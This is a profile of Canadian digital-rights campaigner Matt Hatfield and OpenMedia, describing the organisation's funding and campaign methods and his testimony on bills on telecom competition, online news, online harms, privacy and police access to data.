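# Matt Hatfield: digital-rights campaigner and executive director of OpenMedia

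## Hatfield's career and how OpenMedia campaigns

Matt Hatfield campaigns in Canada for digital rights, meaning privacy, free expression and access to information on the internet and digital services. He is executive director of OpenMedia, a Vancouver non-profit that advocates for an open, affordable internet free of surveillance. He has testified before House of Commons and Senate committees on bills and studies about online news, privacy and artificial intelligence.

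Lawmakers hear from Hatfield mainly because he claims to speak for ordinary internet users, which few other witnesses on these subjects can do. Telephone companies, platforms and police forces employ people to brief politicians, but the companies' customers and the people subject to policing mostly do not. When a Senate committee studying AI called him in April 2026, he introduced OpenMedia as a community of 230,000 Canadians, according to the transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). The others on his panel were a cybersecurity lawyer and a team of researchers from Stanford and the University of Texas who study the harms of chatbots. Hatfield is not trained as a lawyer or a scientist, and his contribution was to represent OpenMedia's community.

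Most government bills start in the House of Commons, where members debate the principle, send the bill to a committee that hears witnesses and can amend the text, and then vote on the result. The Senate repeats much the same stages, and the bill becomes law once both chambers have agreed on one text and the governor general has given royal assent. If the parliamentary session ends before then, the bill dies, and a government that still wants it ordinarily has to start again. Campaigners can therefore ask for changes at two committee stages, and delay can stop a bill just as a vote can. Bill C-27, a 2022 bill on privacy and AI that Hatfield tried hard to amend, never passed.

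### From IFEX to OpenMedia

Hatfield has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of British Columbia and a master's in global affairs from the University of Toronto. His OpenMedia biography lists, without dates, earlier work with the UN Environment Programme and with Canopy, a forest-protection group, followed by five years "leading international digital rights advocacy" at IFEX. It describes what these jobs had in common as "bridging the gap between good policy and messy political reality", a phrase that has been on the page since at least 2021.

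IFEX is a network of free-expression groups. It was founded in 1992 and has more than 100 member organisations in over 70 countries, according to *IFEX*, a profile on Safety of Journalists, a website that works in cooperation with UNESCO. The members do the local work, and the network links them so that a campaign in one country can draw on pressure from others. IFEX's *Who We Are* cites its long effort to end impunity for people who attack journalists. After lobbying by IFEX and its members, the UN General Assembly in 2013 recognised 2 November as an international day against such impunity.

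Hatfield's IFEX author page, *Matt Hatfield*, links to two articles that give some idea of his work there. One covers the crackdown on free expression that followed the failed coup in Turkey, and the other covers surveillance balloons in Santiago, Chile. For the balloon article, IFEX spoke to Paz Peña, advocacy director of the Chilean group Derechos Digitales, about the successes and setbacks of a campaign to have a court stop round-the-clock filming of the city from the air. The campaigners had promoted the right to privacy with a picture of kittens playing with the balloons. The article shows how a small group can make an abstract right vivid enough for the public to care about while its case is in court, and OpenMedia's campaigns work in a similar way.

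Hatfield moved to OpenMedia sometime between the middle of 2017 and April 2021, but no more exact date is available. He was presumably still writing for IFEX in the middle of 2017, because the Turkey article describes the coup attempt of July 2016 as a year old. OpenMedia's staff page on 13 April 2021 already listed him as campaigns director.

Hatfield became executive director between June and November 2023. Laura Tribe, who had also worked at IFEX, held the post when the Internet Archive copied OpenMedia's *Our Team* in October 2021. Lisa Jackson was interim executive director during 2022, and OpenMedia's staff pages list her in that role in February and September, with Hatfield still running campaigns. Tribe then came back. Hatfield was still campaigns director on 31 May 2023, the date on his opening remarks to a Senate committee, *The impact of the Online News Act, Bill C-18, on Canadians*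 (Hatfield, 2023). Tribe's undated parting letter, OpenMedia's *Saying Farewell*, names no successor, but she wrote of the battles awaiting the team "this fall" and of the regulator's work to carry out the Online Streaming Act, which became law that April. That puts her departure in the late summer or autumn of 2023.

### What OpenMedia is and who pays for it

Steve Anderson founded OpenMedia in the late 2000s, and its first concern was whether Canadians could get internet access at a fair price and on fair terms. Phillip Djwa, then chair of the board, wrote in *Letter to the Community* that more than 50 people had applied to succeed Anderson. The board chose Tribe, who was already on the staff. Many of the victories she listed in her farewell letter still concerned access and cost. They included victories on data caps and wireless prices, a government commitment to universal connectivity,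 and a new policy direction for the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the country's telecom regulator, to give priority to customers and affordability. She named Bell, Telus and Rogers, the three companies that dominate the Canadian market, as the opponents.

Hatfield told senators in May 2023 that OpenMedia was a community of "over 180,000 people in Canada", and in April 2026 he put it at 230,000 Canadians. He did not define membership in his opening remarks on either occasion. The figures probably count people who have signed up or taken part in a campaign, which is a much looser tie than paying dues to a union or a party.

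The staff has shrunk over a longer period. In *Today is my last day at OpenMedia*, a former employee, jdtabish, recalled joining as the fifth person ever hired and leaving as one of seventeen full-time staff. By September 2022 OpenMedia listed eleven people, including three campaigners working under Hatfield and two fundraisers. Its current page lists four: Hatfield, an operations director, a policy engagement manager, and a project and communications officer who coordinates campaigns. The 2022 campaigner and fundraiser posts no longer appear. An organisation of four has to be selective about which issues it campaigns on, and much of what it says publicly is bound to come from Hatfield.

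OpenMedia is funded by small donors, companies and other non-profits. Alana Schultz wrote for OpenMedia in the late 2010s, about ten years after its founding, that grassroots donations made up more than half of its funding. OpenMedia gave the same share in a thank-you note after a month-long crowdfunding drive, adding that its range of supporters meant it was "not counting on any single major donor". Both figures come from OpenMedia itself, and neither establishes the current share.

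The corporate donors are where a critic would start. In 2021 the top tier of business supporters in OpenMedia's *Individual Supporters*, at $20,000 or more, held one name, the internet provider TekSavvy. The next tier, at $10,000 or more, included:

- Distributel, another independent provider
- Tucows, which sells internet domain names
- the Canadian Internet Registration Authority (CIRA), which manages the .ca domain
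- IFEX, Hatfield's former employer

The Competitive Network Operators of Canada, a trade association of smaller providers, came below them. InfluenceWatch's *OpenMedia* reports that in 2022–23 TekSavvy and the search company DuckDuckGo each gave more than $20,000, Tucows and the Internet Society more than $10,000, and the trade association and Twitter more than $5,000. InfluenceWatch is critical of OpenMedia, which it describes as favouring price controls and the censorship of users by platforms, but it took these figures from OpenMedia's supporters' page.

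Independent providers such as TekSavvy sell internet service partly over lines they rent from the big companies, at wholesale rates that the CRTC regulates. OpenMedia campaigns on those rates, so a ruling it welcomes on behalf of customers can also be worth a good deal to TekSavvy, its largest business donor. Its privacy campaigns can similarly benefit other companies that have given it money. DuckDuckGo promotes itself as not tracking people, and TunnelBear and Private Internet Access sell tools for hiding internet traffic. OpenMedia's current board also includes a director at CIRA and a policy specialist at Tucows, and an earlier member ran network operations at a small provider after years as an engineer at TekSavvy.

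In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a website that reproduces parliamentary proceedings, a Member of Parliament began by asking OpenMedia's witness, a Ms. Henry, where the organisation got its funding. OpenMedia has a written editorial independence policy, which says that its mandate, not its funders, drives the content of its campaigns. Outsiders cannot test this promise, particularly because its list of funders gives tiers rather than exact sums. The small donations are a better defence, because if they still make up more than half of the budget, OpenMedia could lose TekSavvy's funding and carry on. The companies that fund OpenMedia are probably paying for advocacy they already agree with. That doesn't make the advocacy wrong, but a legislator weighing OpenMedia's evidence on wholesale prices should know who benefits.

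### How a campaign runs

OpenMedia typically begins a campaign by surveying its supporters about what worries them and how far they would go, and the answers help set its demands. Staff then turn a complicated bill into a request that someone can grasp in a minute, and post that request online as a petition or form letter. The titles are blunt, such as "Tell Your MP: Don't Padlock the Internet!", which opposed age checks on websites, and "Police Technology Is out of Control!" Supporters can sign the petition or send the letter, with or without changes, to a member of Parliament or a senator.

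OpenMedia also signs joint letters with civil-liberties groups, academics and others. A politician who ignores a thousand identical emails may still consider a legal argument endorsed by a dozen organisations. When a committee takes up the bill, OpenMedia asks to testify, and Hatfield can then present detailed amendments and point to the messages the members have already received.

Hatfield's campaign on Bill C-18, the Online News Act, combined testimony to Parliament with letters from OpenMedia's community. The bill set out to make large platforms pay news publishers. Hatfield testified to a House committee in October 2022 and to the Senate committee in May 2023. He told the senators that over 12,000 community members had written to them asking for fixes. OpenMedia preferred that the Senate reject the bill and replace it with a simpler scheme to support the media. If the senators would not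 do that, Hatfield asked them at least to make the deals between platforms and publishers fully public, a request that senators who liked the bill could still agree to. Parliament passed the bill in June 2023.

It is hard to judge how often the method works. In her farewell letter, Tribe credited the community with more than a dozen achievements over eight years, including defeating Bell's "FairPlay" proposal for blocking websites and stopping the sale of the .ORG domain to a private equity firm. Some of these are outcomes, though other groups campaigned on the same issues and Tribe did not try to separate OpenMedia's share. Others are only actions, such as criticising the chair of the CRTC for having beers with Bell's chief executive, which may have been good publicity but changed no rule by itself. The letter was written to thank supporters and it would be unfair to read it as an evaluation,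 but it suggests that OpenMedia is most confident when it is trying to stop something.

### What a form letter proves

OpenMedia's campaigns, including the one that produced 12,000 letters on Bill C-18, give people a form letter to send. Hatfield defended this method to senators in April 2026. He guessed that many of them had first come across OpenMedia through an email from someone taking part in a campaign. He called the form letter "a starting point" and said that some people send it unchanged, many add their own thoughts, and some delete the text and write that OpenMedia is completely wrong. He described the result as "a meaningful pulse check" and one of the main ways the public can reach the political system between elections.

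An obvious objection is that mass letters measure organisation more than opinion. OpenMedia chooses the subject, writes the first draft and prompts people who have already shown that they tend to agree with it. A longer mailing list or a better subject line would produce more letters even if nobody had changed their mind. By Hatfield's figures for 2023, about one in fifteen members of the community wrote to senators, and they were a tiny fraction of a country of some 40 million. The letters don't show what everyone else thought about Bill C-18, or whether they had thought about it at all.

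Hatfield can answer part of this. Many people who respond to an opinion poll have never considered the question before, whereas someone who sends a letter cared enough to act. On a dull subject such as wholesale internet rates, letters may be an MP's only sign that any voter is paying attention. People who rewrite the letter or argue with it are also plainly doing more than lending their names. But he gave the senators no figures for how many people fall into each group, and those figures would matter more than the total. If a third of the writers add something of their own, the letters are worth reading one by one, but if only one in fifty does, an MP's office would miss little by just counting them. A "pulse check" is in any case a modest claim, since it can show that a number of people are worked up about a bill but not that Canadians as a whole want it changed.

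In 2023 Hatfield acknowledged that many senators were frustrated at hearing from Canadians they believed to be badly misinformed, and warned that generative AI would make the problem worse. By 2026 his worry extended to letters in general. He argued that AI agents able to write any number of plausible messages are about to "sweep all of this away", because an office that receives them will not be able to tell which messages come from constituents. He conceded to the Senate of Canada committee that both OpenMedia's systems and the government's are "relatively unsophisticated" in how they gather public input, and he asked for a public platform that confirms a participant is a real resident without tying that person's identity to their opinions. A senator who fully accepted his warning about AI agents would have good reason to give less weight to OpenMedia's letters too, at least until such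 a platform exists.

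## Rules for telecom companies and online platforms

### Telecom prices and the Rogers–Shaw merger

Hatfield blames Canada's high phone and internet prices on a lack of competition for Bell, Telus and Rogers. In March 2021 Rogers agreed to buy Shaw, a western cable and internet company that also owned a mobile carrier, Freedom Mobile. Hatfield and Erin Knight, who led OpenMedia's work on internet access, testified against the deal to the House heritage committee in February 2022. Knight said in *Rogers-Shaw* that they opposed the deal under any circumstances.

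The hearing was about local news, so Hatfield discussed media ownership as well as prices. He said Rogers and Shaw combined would have 47% of English-language subscribers and a broadband network reaching 80% of households, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Rogers was borrowing heavily to buy Shaw, and he expected it to recover the money by raising prices or cutting newsrooms. He dismissed its promises to expand news coverage as "sops" that nobody could enforce.

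The Competition Bureau, the federal agency that polices mergers, moved to block the deal that May. Hatfield welcomed the decision in OpenMedia's *Competition Bureau seeks to block Rogers-Shaw buyout* (2022), where he called Shaw the most successful competitor the three big companies had ever had. But the bureau lost its case before the Competition Tribunal, and the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the deal final approval on 31 March 2023.

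The government based its case for approval on Freedom Mobile going to the Quebec carrier Videotron. Champagne had refused to let Rogers take over all of Shaw's wireless licences, according to TeleGeography's *Shaw Thing*. Videotron had to keep the licences for at least ten years, bring 5G to Freedom's existing territory within two years and expand into Manitoba, according to *Talk of 'betrayal' as Canada OKs Rogers-Shaw merger* on the trade site Telecoms.com. Champagne argued that a fourth national carrier on these terms would bring prices down. If prices didn't fall, he said in The Canadian Press' *A quick look at some of the reaction to Ottawa's approval*, he would seek new powers to lower them.

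In *Opening Remarks* to a Senate committee, Hatfield (2024) hoped that Videotron would succeed but saw no reason to be confident that one of the big three wouldn't buy it in five or ten years. He thought the CRTC had spent more than a decade on an unworkable strategy of getting new companies to build their own networks. Networks cost so much that even Bell and Telus share much of their mobile infrastructure. His preferred remedy was to make network owners sell access at fair rates to rivals, including mobile carriers that own no towers. His alternative was a public telecom service, which he conceded was an expensive option and "not currently a popular one".

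The usual argument against forced resale is that a company has less reason to build a line if it must rent it cheaply to competitors. Hatfield did not address this argument in his remarks, though it matters most in places that still lack fast service. His account of Shaw changed somewhat after the merger. In 2024 he told senators that Shaw had admitted to investors that it could never grow large enough to succeed. If so, blocking the sale might have preserved a struggling competitor for only a few more years.

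### Users' uploads and the Online Streaming Act

The Online Streaming Act, Bill C-11 of 2022, extended Canada's broadcasting law to services such as Netflix, Spotify and YouTube. It let the CRTC require them to help fund Canadian programming and make it easier to find.

Supporters saw this as a matter of fairness and cultural survival. Canadian broadcasters already had to support local production, while foreign streaming companies competed with them for the same audience. In a comment on *From Making Web Giants Pay to Making Taxpayers Pay* (Geist, 2026), a reader wrote that global streamers take $6–7 billion a year in Canadian revenue and collect large production tax credits. The reader argued that filming in Toronto as a stand-in for New York shouldn't excuse them from supporting Canadian stories.

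Hatfield told the House heritage committee on 24 May that OpenMedia's community was interested in seeing Canadian stories told. He objected mainly to how the bill treated ordinary people's videos and podcasts (Hatfield, 2022, *Opening Remarks*). The government said that the bill excluded them, but subsection 4.1(2) brought uploads back under the CRTC's control based on three criteria: whether they earned revenue, had a unique identifier and appeared on a service registered with the regulator. Hatfield argued that more or less everything on a major platform met all three. The CRTC's chair, Ian Scott, had confirmed the week before that the bill did cover user content.

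The government answered that it would issue a policy direction telling the CRTC to leave users alone. Hatfield wanted the limit in the law itself, because a later government could change a policy direction "at will". He also opposed the rules on making Canadian content easier to find, and compared them to the government choosing which books go at the front of a bookstore. This comparison is weaker than his point about uploads, because platforms already decide what to feature for commercial reasons. A promotion rule would partly replace the company's preferences, not only the viewer's.

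Parliament passed the bill in April 2023 with an exception for some uploads still in it. That November, the government directed the CRTC not to regulate social media creators, which gave users the protection Hatfield wanted, though in a form he distrusted.

In June 2026, less than two weeks after the CRTC ruled on what streaming companies must contribute, the government announced a new policy direction to override the ruling. It promised the industry $600 million in public money to replace the lost contributions. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said the CRTC's requirements could raise prices for consumers. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a long-standing critic of the act, thought the real reason was trade negotiations with the United States.

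### Making platforms pay for news

The Online News Act, Bill C-18, required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to publishers whose news appeared on their services, with arbitration if the talks failed. In practice, the law applied to Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Geist recorded in July 2023 that the minister responsible, Pablo Rodriguez, had called it a market-based approach.

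Supporters of the Online News Act argued that publishers could not bargain fairly with companies that dominated search and advertising. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters said in *Meta's news blocking highlights need for Bill C-18, the Online News Act* that news organisations needed the law to have a fair chance of compensation. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca said that platforms sell advertising around material that publishers and users create for them at no charge.

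Hatfield disputed that platforms owed publishers for links. He had already told the Rogers–Shaw hearing that quality news had never been profitable by itself. Newspapers used to bundle it with classifieds, sports and entertainment, and lost that income when other online services took over those functions. On this view, a link sends readers to a publisher and takes nothing from it. He also objected to how Bill C-18 chose its beneficiaries. In *Opening Remarks* of 28 October, Hatfield (2022) asked "who's in Bill C-18, and who's out?" and whether the public could ever check that the answer was fair.

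When the bill became law, Meta confirmed that it would block news in Canada (Geist, 2023). The block began on 1 August 2023. In an OpenMedia (2023) statement that day, Hatfield called the law "a slow-motion catastrophe" and pointed out that the companies had warned of this for months. Later that month, in *The Online News Act is a dismal failure that must be replaced*, Hatfield (2023) argued for starting again.

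Erik Peinert of the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that opposes concentrated corporate power, blamed Meta. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he told MPs that the company had done nearly the same thing in 2021 to extract concessions. That is a serious argument against giving way, since a company that wins by blocking news in one country will try it in the next. But the threat worked only because Meta was willing to go without Canadian news. If news had been worth as much to Meta as the bill's supporters believed, a long block should have hurt the company enough to make it pay.

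In November 2023 Google agreed to pay news organisations a total of $100 million a year and kept news in its search results. In *Canada's Online News Act*, a hostile report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, Klassen (2024) still called the law a disaster for free expression. Hatfield had been right to take Meta's threat seriously, but OpenMedia was too pessimistic about Google when it warned in its August statement that the law would bring no new funding for journalism.

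### Would a flat tax have worked better?

At the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026, a senator asked Hatfield how Canada could protect journalism. Hatfield replied that most platforms "do not really need journalism". He said they will take accurate reporting if it is available, but can entertain and even inform their users without it. He thought "a simple flat tax on tech firms", such as the digital services tax, with part of the money spent on news, would have been better in many ways.

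Canada had enacted that tax in 2024, at 3% of what large digital companies earned from Canadian users. A clear advantage of such a tax is that Meta could not escape it by removing news, as it could with C-18.

President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due. The government put the formal repeal in its budget bill that November, as Geist (2025) reported. Hatfield was therefore praising a policy that Ottawa had already given up, and his wording ("would have been better") suggests that he knew it. The streaming contributions also ran into trouble during trade talks, so the failure doesn't count against his idea alone. But a flat tax aimed mostly at American companies is an easy target, and he did not explain to senators how a second attempt would survive.

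The tax would also have needed a rule for distributing the money, which was never reserved for journalism. Someone would have had to decide which newsrooms qualified, a question Hatfield accused the government of avoiding in C-18. He admitted that the design of a compensation scheme was "up in the air".

Canada already decides which news organisations qualify for its journalism tax credit, which refunds 35% of a journalist's pay, up to $29,750 per journalist, to those that meet a federal standard. The credit cost about $71 million in 2024. In April 2026 the government extended it to broadcasters, which Geist (2026) expected would roughly double the cost and send tens of millions of dollars to companies including Bell and Rogers. That autumn's budget went further, and one of Geist's headlines put its spending on culture and news at $1.5 billion. The government has in effect adopted Hatfield's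 idea of supporting news with public money, but not his idea that technology companies should provide that money.

### Online harms and the split of Bill C-63

Hatfield has been more willing to support regulation of harmful content. When the government first proposed an online harms law in 2021, OpenMedia called it a blueprint for one of the most censored and surveilled internets in the democratic world. The government withdrew the plan, consulted widely and introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, in February 2024. In a press release, OpenMedia called the bill "a positive step forward".

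Part 1 of the bill made platforms responsible for reducing users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Hatfield told MPs it was an "enormous, night-and-day improvement" on the 2021 plan. He liked that platforms would have to write down the risks on their services and what they were doing about them. He argued that a law punishing platforms for every bad post would push them to surveil and censor everyone.

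The government had packaged Part 1 with tougher criminal penalties for hate and a new way to bring hate speech complaints under human rights law. The argument for combining them was that rules for platforms don't address the people who post hatred. Hatfield thought the package "badly obscured" the good work in Part 1, and OpenMedia joined other groups in asking the government to split the bill. In September 2024, he discussed the bill's prospects on Geist's podcast, Law Bytes, as Parliament returned with the government in a minority.

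The government agreed to the split that December. Hatfield welcomed it but told MPs not to be "a rubber stamp". He wanted platforms and the new regulator to assess in writing how each safety plan would affect privacy and free expression, and he wanted stronger protection for encrypted messages. He advised the committee to take its time. The bill died when the session ended in January 2025, though an earlier split might have saved Part 1.

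### Bill C-34: a duty of care and a ban for under-16s

The government tried again on 10 June 2026 with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would again place a duty of care on large platforms, which would have to prepare safety plans for approval by a new Digital Safety Commission. Penalties could reach $20 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, according to privacy lawyer David Fraser's *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access* (2026). The biggest addition was a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, unless the Commission exempts the service.

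The bill would also require companies to prevent AI chatbots from impersonating humans or professionals and from encouraging unhealthy emotional relationships with users. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies this on the grounds that chatbots interact directly and persistently with people and sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour. Researchers on Hatfield's panel at the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications had described users who died or became delusional after long conversations with chatbots. One of them, the psychologist Desmond Ong, favoured heavy restrictions and a separate product for children rather than a ban.

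In OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), published the day the government introduced the bill, Hatfield said that MPs "should keep moving forward" with the duty of care but objected to provisions that could require a face scan or identity document for dozens of everyday services, from gaming to community message boards. Howard Sapers, executive director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, was more critical. He said in a statement that the bill's obligations were too sweeping and called it "a blank check for federal power".

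Hatfield testified to the House heritage committee on 17 November. His three requests, as reported by Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, were:

- to make the Commission more independent of cabinet, with MPs from all parties vetting nominees
- to require written assessments of how safety measures affect users' rights, as he had asked for in C-63
- to drop the age limits

If MPs kept the age limits, he wanted no young person removed from a platform until the Commission had defined good practice and given platforms a fair chance to meet it. He also wanted the Privacy Commissioner to approve any method of checking age. None of the three requests was specifically about the chatbot rules.

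OpenMedia's main evidence against the ban came from Australia, where a similar one had been in force for about a year. Schuler cited studies finding that 70 to 85% of under-16s there were still on social media. That shows the Australian ban is easy to evade, but it could still have helped the rest. OpenMedia's June statement made the stronger point that early reports showed no drop in complaints about cyberbullying or image abuse.

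Advocates of tougher child-safety rules answer that waiting does harm too. Griffin (2026) reported in *'Waiting too long'* that young people were among those asking for a stronger bill in October. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Miller told the committee that online hate had led people to kill or harm themselves and to attack others, and a witness who supported the bill said that twenty years of self-regulation had failed. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne had argued in April that some teenagers will always get around a ban and that the aim is to reduce harm. Hatfield also wants the duty of care, but he disagrees with the bill's supporters about whether keeping children off platforms adds enough safety to justify checking everyone's age.

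It is unclear how intrusive the checks would be. OpenMedia warned of "privacy-invasive age verification for every Canadian" in its campaign letter, *Fix Bill C-34*. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults using their search and posting history, and to require photo identification or a face scan only from people who seem close to 16. Studying people's history to guess their age would still intrude on their privacy.

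Timing may be the easier problem to fix. The ban would probably start before the Commission could exempt anyone. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that by the government's own estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Liberal MPs defended the scheme as an "earned exemption", but a service can't earn an exemption before the Commission exists. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who has advised the government on online harms, urged the committee to delay the ban until the Commission can review safety plans, a proposal close to Hatfield's fallback.

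On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which changes succeed. He has said he is open to amendments, though MediaPolicy.ca notes that ministers always say so and rarely mean it. Of Hatfield's requests, a delay to the ban probably has the best chance. A French court struck down a similar ban in August, and the government expects a constitutional challenge to its own, so it has reason to avoid banning teenagers from services it may later exempt.

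## Privacy and police access to personal data

### Consent and Bill C-27

Hatfield wants people to control what companies and political parties do with their personal data, and he wants narrow limits on what police and intelligence agencies can demand. He urged Parliament to close the gaps in the government's main bill on company data and then pass it. On police access, he accepted that some new investigative powers could be useful but asked MPs to strike most of the part of the government's bill that would require companies to build and maintain ways to supply data.

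The privacy half of Bill C-27 would have replaced PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for companies. Under PIPEDA the Privacy Commissioner investigates complaints and issues findings but cannot fine anyone. C-27 would have let the commissioner recommend fines for a new tribunal to impose. Hatfield told the House industry committee on 2 November 2023 that the bill's "great changes" included the penalties and a promised amendment recognising privacy as a human right, according to OpenMedia's *Canada must regulate AI right, not first* (2023).

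Hatfield warned that tough penalties would do no good if companies could easily avoid them, and he thought Bill C-27's exceptions to consent would let them. The bill would have allowed a company to use personal data without consent for certain business activities that a reasonable person would expect, or where the company judged that its own "legitimate interest" outweighed any harm to the individual. Hatfield asked MPs to remove the exceptions and guarantee "ongoing, informed, withdrawable consent for all use of our data".

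Taken literally, that goes too far, because a bank has to look for fraud whether or not the fraudster agrees. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a post on a privacy lawyer's blog, makes a similar point about the consent rules in a later bill, arguing that a cashier shouldn't have to recite the foreseeable consequences to someone who taps a card to buy a burger. The exception for legitimate interests deserves the criticism more, because the company that wants the data would do the weighing. Hatfield's opening remarks did not distinguish between the two exceptions.

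He also wanted the law to cover every non-governmental body, including political parties, firms that sell data tools to governments, and non-profits such as OpenMedia. Including his own organisation made the request more credible, since OpenMedia depends on a list of people who have joined its campaigns. He said this community included nearly 300,000 people in Canada, well above the figure he had given senators that May. He asked MPs to take the AI law out of C-27 and finish the privacy part, but the whole bill died.

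### Political parties and Bill C-4

Hatfield told the industry committee that no other advanced democracy exempts the political parties that write its privacy rules from following them. The government then moved further from his position. According to Geist (2026), Bill C-4, presented as a set of affordability measures, exempted federal parties from provincial privacy laws and gave them a weaker system that applied retroactively to 2000. In *The need to fix Bill C-4*, his remarks to the Senate legal committee on 12 February, Hatfield (2026) called this part of the bill "a crude fig leaf" and said that whatever vague description a party put in its own privacy policy would satisfy it.

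According to Hatfield, the parties argued that ordinary privacy law would be too burdensome during an election. The argument has some merit, since campaigns are short and rely on volunteers, and a complaint in the last week could tie up a party when it has least time to respond. Hatfield proposed reviewing the parties' conduct after the vote and applying any penalties or conditions to their next campaign. That would solve the timing problem, but parties would still have to train volunteers to handle data properly. The parties could also argue that a national campaign needs one set of rules, but PIPEDA is a federal law and would provide one. Neither argument justifies the retroactive exemption, because it covers elections that are already over.

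Hatfield had recently met companies that work for the federal parties. He said they boasted of aiming messages at a handful of people in particular offices, such as senators' staff, and of finding out whether a given person had voted. He did not name the companies, so senators could not easily check the claims. He also cited a poll that OpenMedia and a British Columbia privacy group had run "some years back", in which 72% of Canadians wanted privacy laws to apply to parties.

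Hatfield asked the senators to reject this part of the bill and insist on putting parties under PIPEDA. They chose a milder option, a sunset clause requiring a better system within three years. According to Geist, the government rejected even that and rushed the bill to royal assent within hours. By May 2026 party privacy was in another government bill, and Geist accused the government of again trying to cut debate short. OpenMedia's usual method of pressuring MPs was poorly suited to this fight. Hatfield said the Liberals, Conservatives and NDP all wanted the exemption, so there was no large opposition party to take his side.

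### From Bill C-2 to Bill C-22

Police have sought a new lawful access law for more than two decades. The government proposed one in June 2025 as part of Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act. According to OpenMedia's *Civil Society to Carney*, the bill would have let police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) demand information about people's online accounts without a warrant. More than 300 organisations joined OpenMedia in calling for the bill's withdrawal. The government dropped lawful access from its border legislation that October, then brought it back as a separate bill, C-22, in March 2026.

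Part 1 of C-22 covers what investigators can ask for. Richard Burchill of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) described how this would work to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security (*Evidence, Number 036*, 2026). An investigation might start with only a phone number or an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Police could demand that a telecom company say whether it serves that number or IP address. They would then have to gather more evidence before asking a judge or justice to order the release of subscriber information, such as a name and address.

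The test for that order is "reasonable grounds to suspect" an offence, a lower standard than "reasonable grounds to believe". A Justice Department lawyer told MPs that police would still need observable facts. Geist (2026) pointed out in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* that the order could reach anyone who provides services to the public, and that officials confirmed this could include a daycare.

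Part 2 is about whether a company is able to hand over what a court has authorised. Canada's existing rule is a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephony. For everything else, companies help if they choose to. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) sets out how C-22 would change that:

- Cabinet would define classes of "core providers", probably including phone and satellite companies, which would have to build and maintain systems for supplying data.
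- The public safety minister could order any electronic service provider, core or not, to develop a particular capability. The orders would be confidential, to avoid tipping off suspects, and the Intelligence Commissioner would have to approve them first.
- Cabinet could require companies to keep specified metadata for up to a year, but not the content of messages, web-browsing history or social media activity.

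C-22 added a requirement for approval by the Intelligence Commissioner, whereas C-2 would only have required the minister to consult the industry minister. C-22 also added an explicit power over metadata, so it was stricter than C-2 about oversight but more open about collecting data on everyone.

### The government's case

The government argues that a warrant is of little use if the company that receives it cannot comply. A provider may hold the right data but be unable to find it quickly, confirm its accuracy or send it securely in a usable format. The government says such problems have stalled investigations into crimes such as online sexual abuse, fraud and terrorism, and prevented others from starting. Mike McGuire, a Public Safety official, told MPs that Canada was the only Western democracy without a comprehensive law requiring providers to build the capabilities needed to comply with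 warrants. He also said that Part 2 gives police and CSIS no new interception powers and no direct access to companies' systems.

CSIS said metadata shows patterns of communication that can help build an investigation. Shannon Hiegel, another Public Safety official, expected the regulations to cover only the most useful types of metadata and to set retention periods of less than a year for many of them. The best argument for retention is that police often learn of a crime late, and surveillance that starts after a judge approves it can't show whom a suspect was calling a month earlier.

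Officials called the bill "encryption-neutral". Some companies encrypt data but hold the keys, and the government wants them to use those keys when they receive a warrant. Other services use end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock. Hiegel said the government would not force those services to decrypt messages, because the bill barred orders that would create a "systemic vulnerability". The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said the bill was never meant to breach encryption and promised amendments to make this clear, according to Narcity's *MPs get an earful from opponents of 'lawful access' bill*, a Canadian Press report.

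### Hatfield's testimony on 2 June

Hatfield told the House public safety committee that only striking most of Part 2 of Bill C-22 would protect Canadians' privacy. He accepted that a version of Part 1 could help police investigate serious crimes. The minister had compared the bill to the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1990s American law that makes phone companies build in wiretaps. In *Bill C-22, an Act respecting Lawful Access* (2026), Hatfield replied that CALEA covers only telecom companies and does not require them to keep metadata, whereas C-22 could also reach online services and hardware makers.

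He said, with less support, that Australia was the only one of Canada's "Five Eyes" intelligence partners to mandate mass retention. Hiegel had told the same committee that Britain keeps metadata for about a year, with some qualifications. Later in the hearing, Hatfield said there was "just nothing like this in any other comparable democracy", which contradicted his own example of Australia.

The minister had spoken of a "filing cabinet" of Canadians' metadata ready for police. Hatfield said that democracies do not keep such files on every citizen in case the files prove useful. Claude DeBellefeuille, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked whether he could accept keeping the metadata for 90 days instead of a year. He said no, because 90 days of metadata would still reveal everyone a person had spoken to and everywhere they had been. He preferred the traditional approach, in which surveillance begins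 once there is a warrant. That would protect people who are never suspected of anything, but he did not say how police should recover records from before the warrant.

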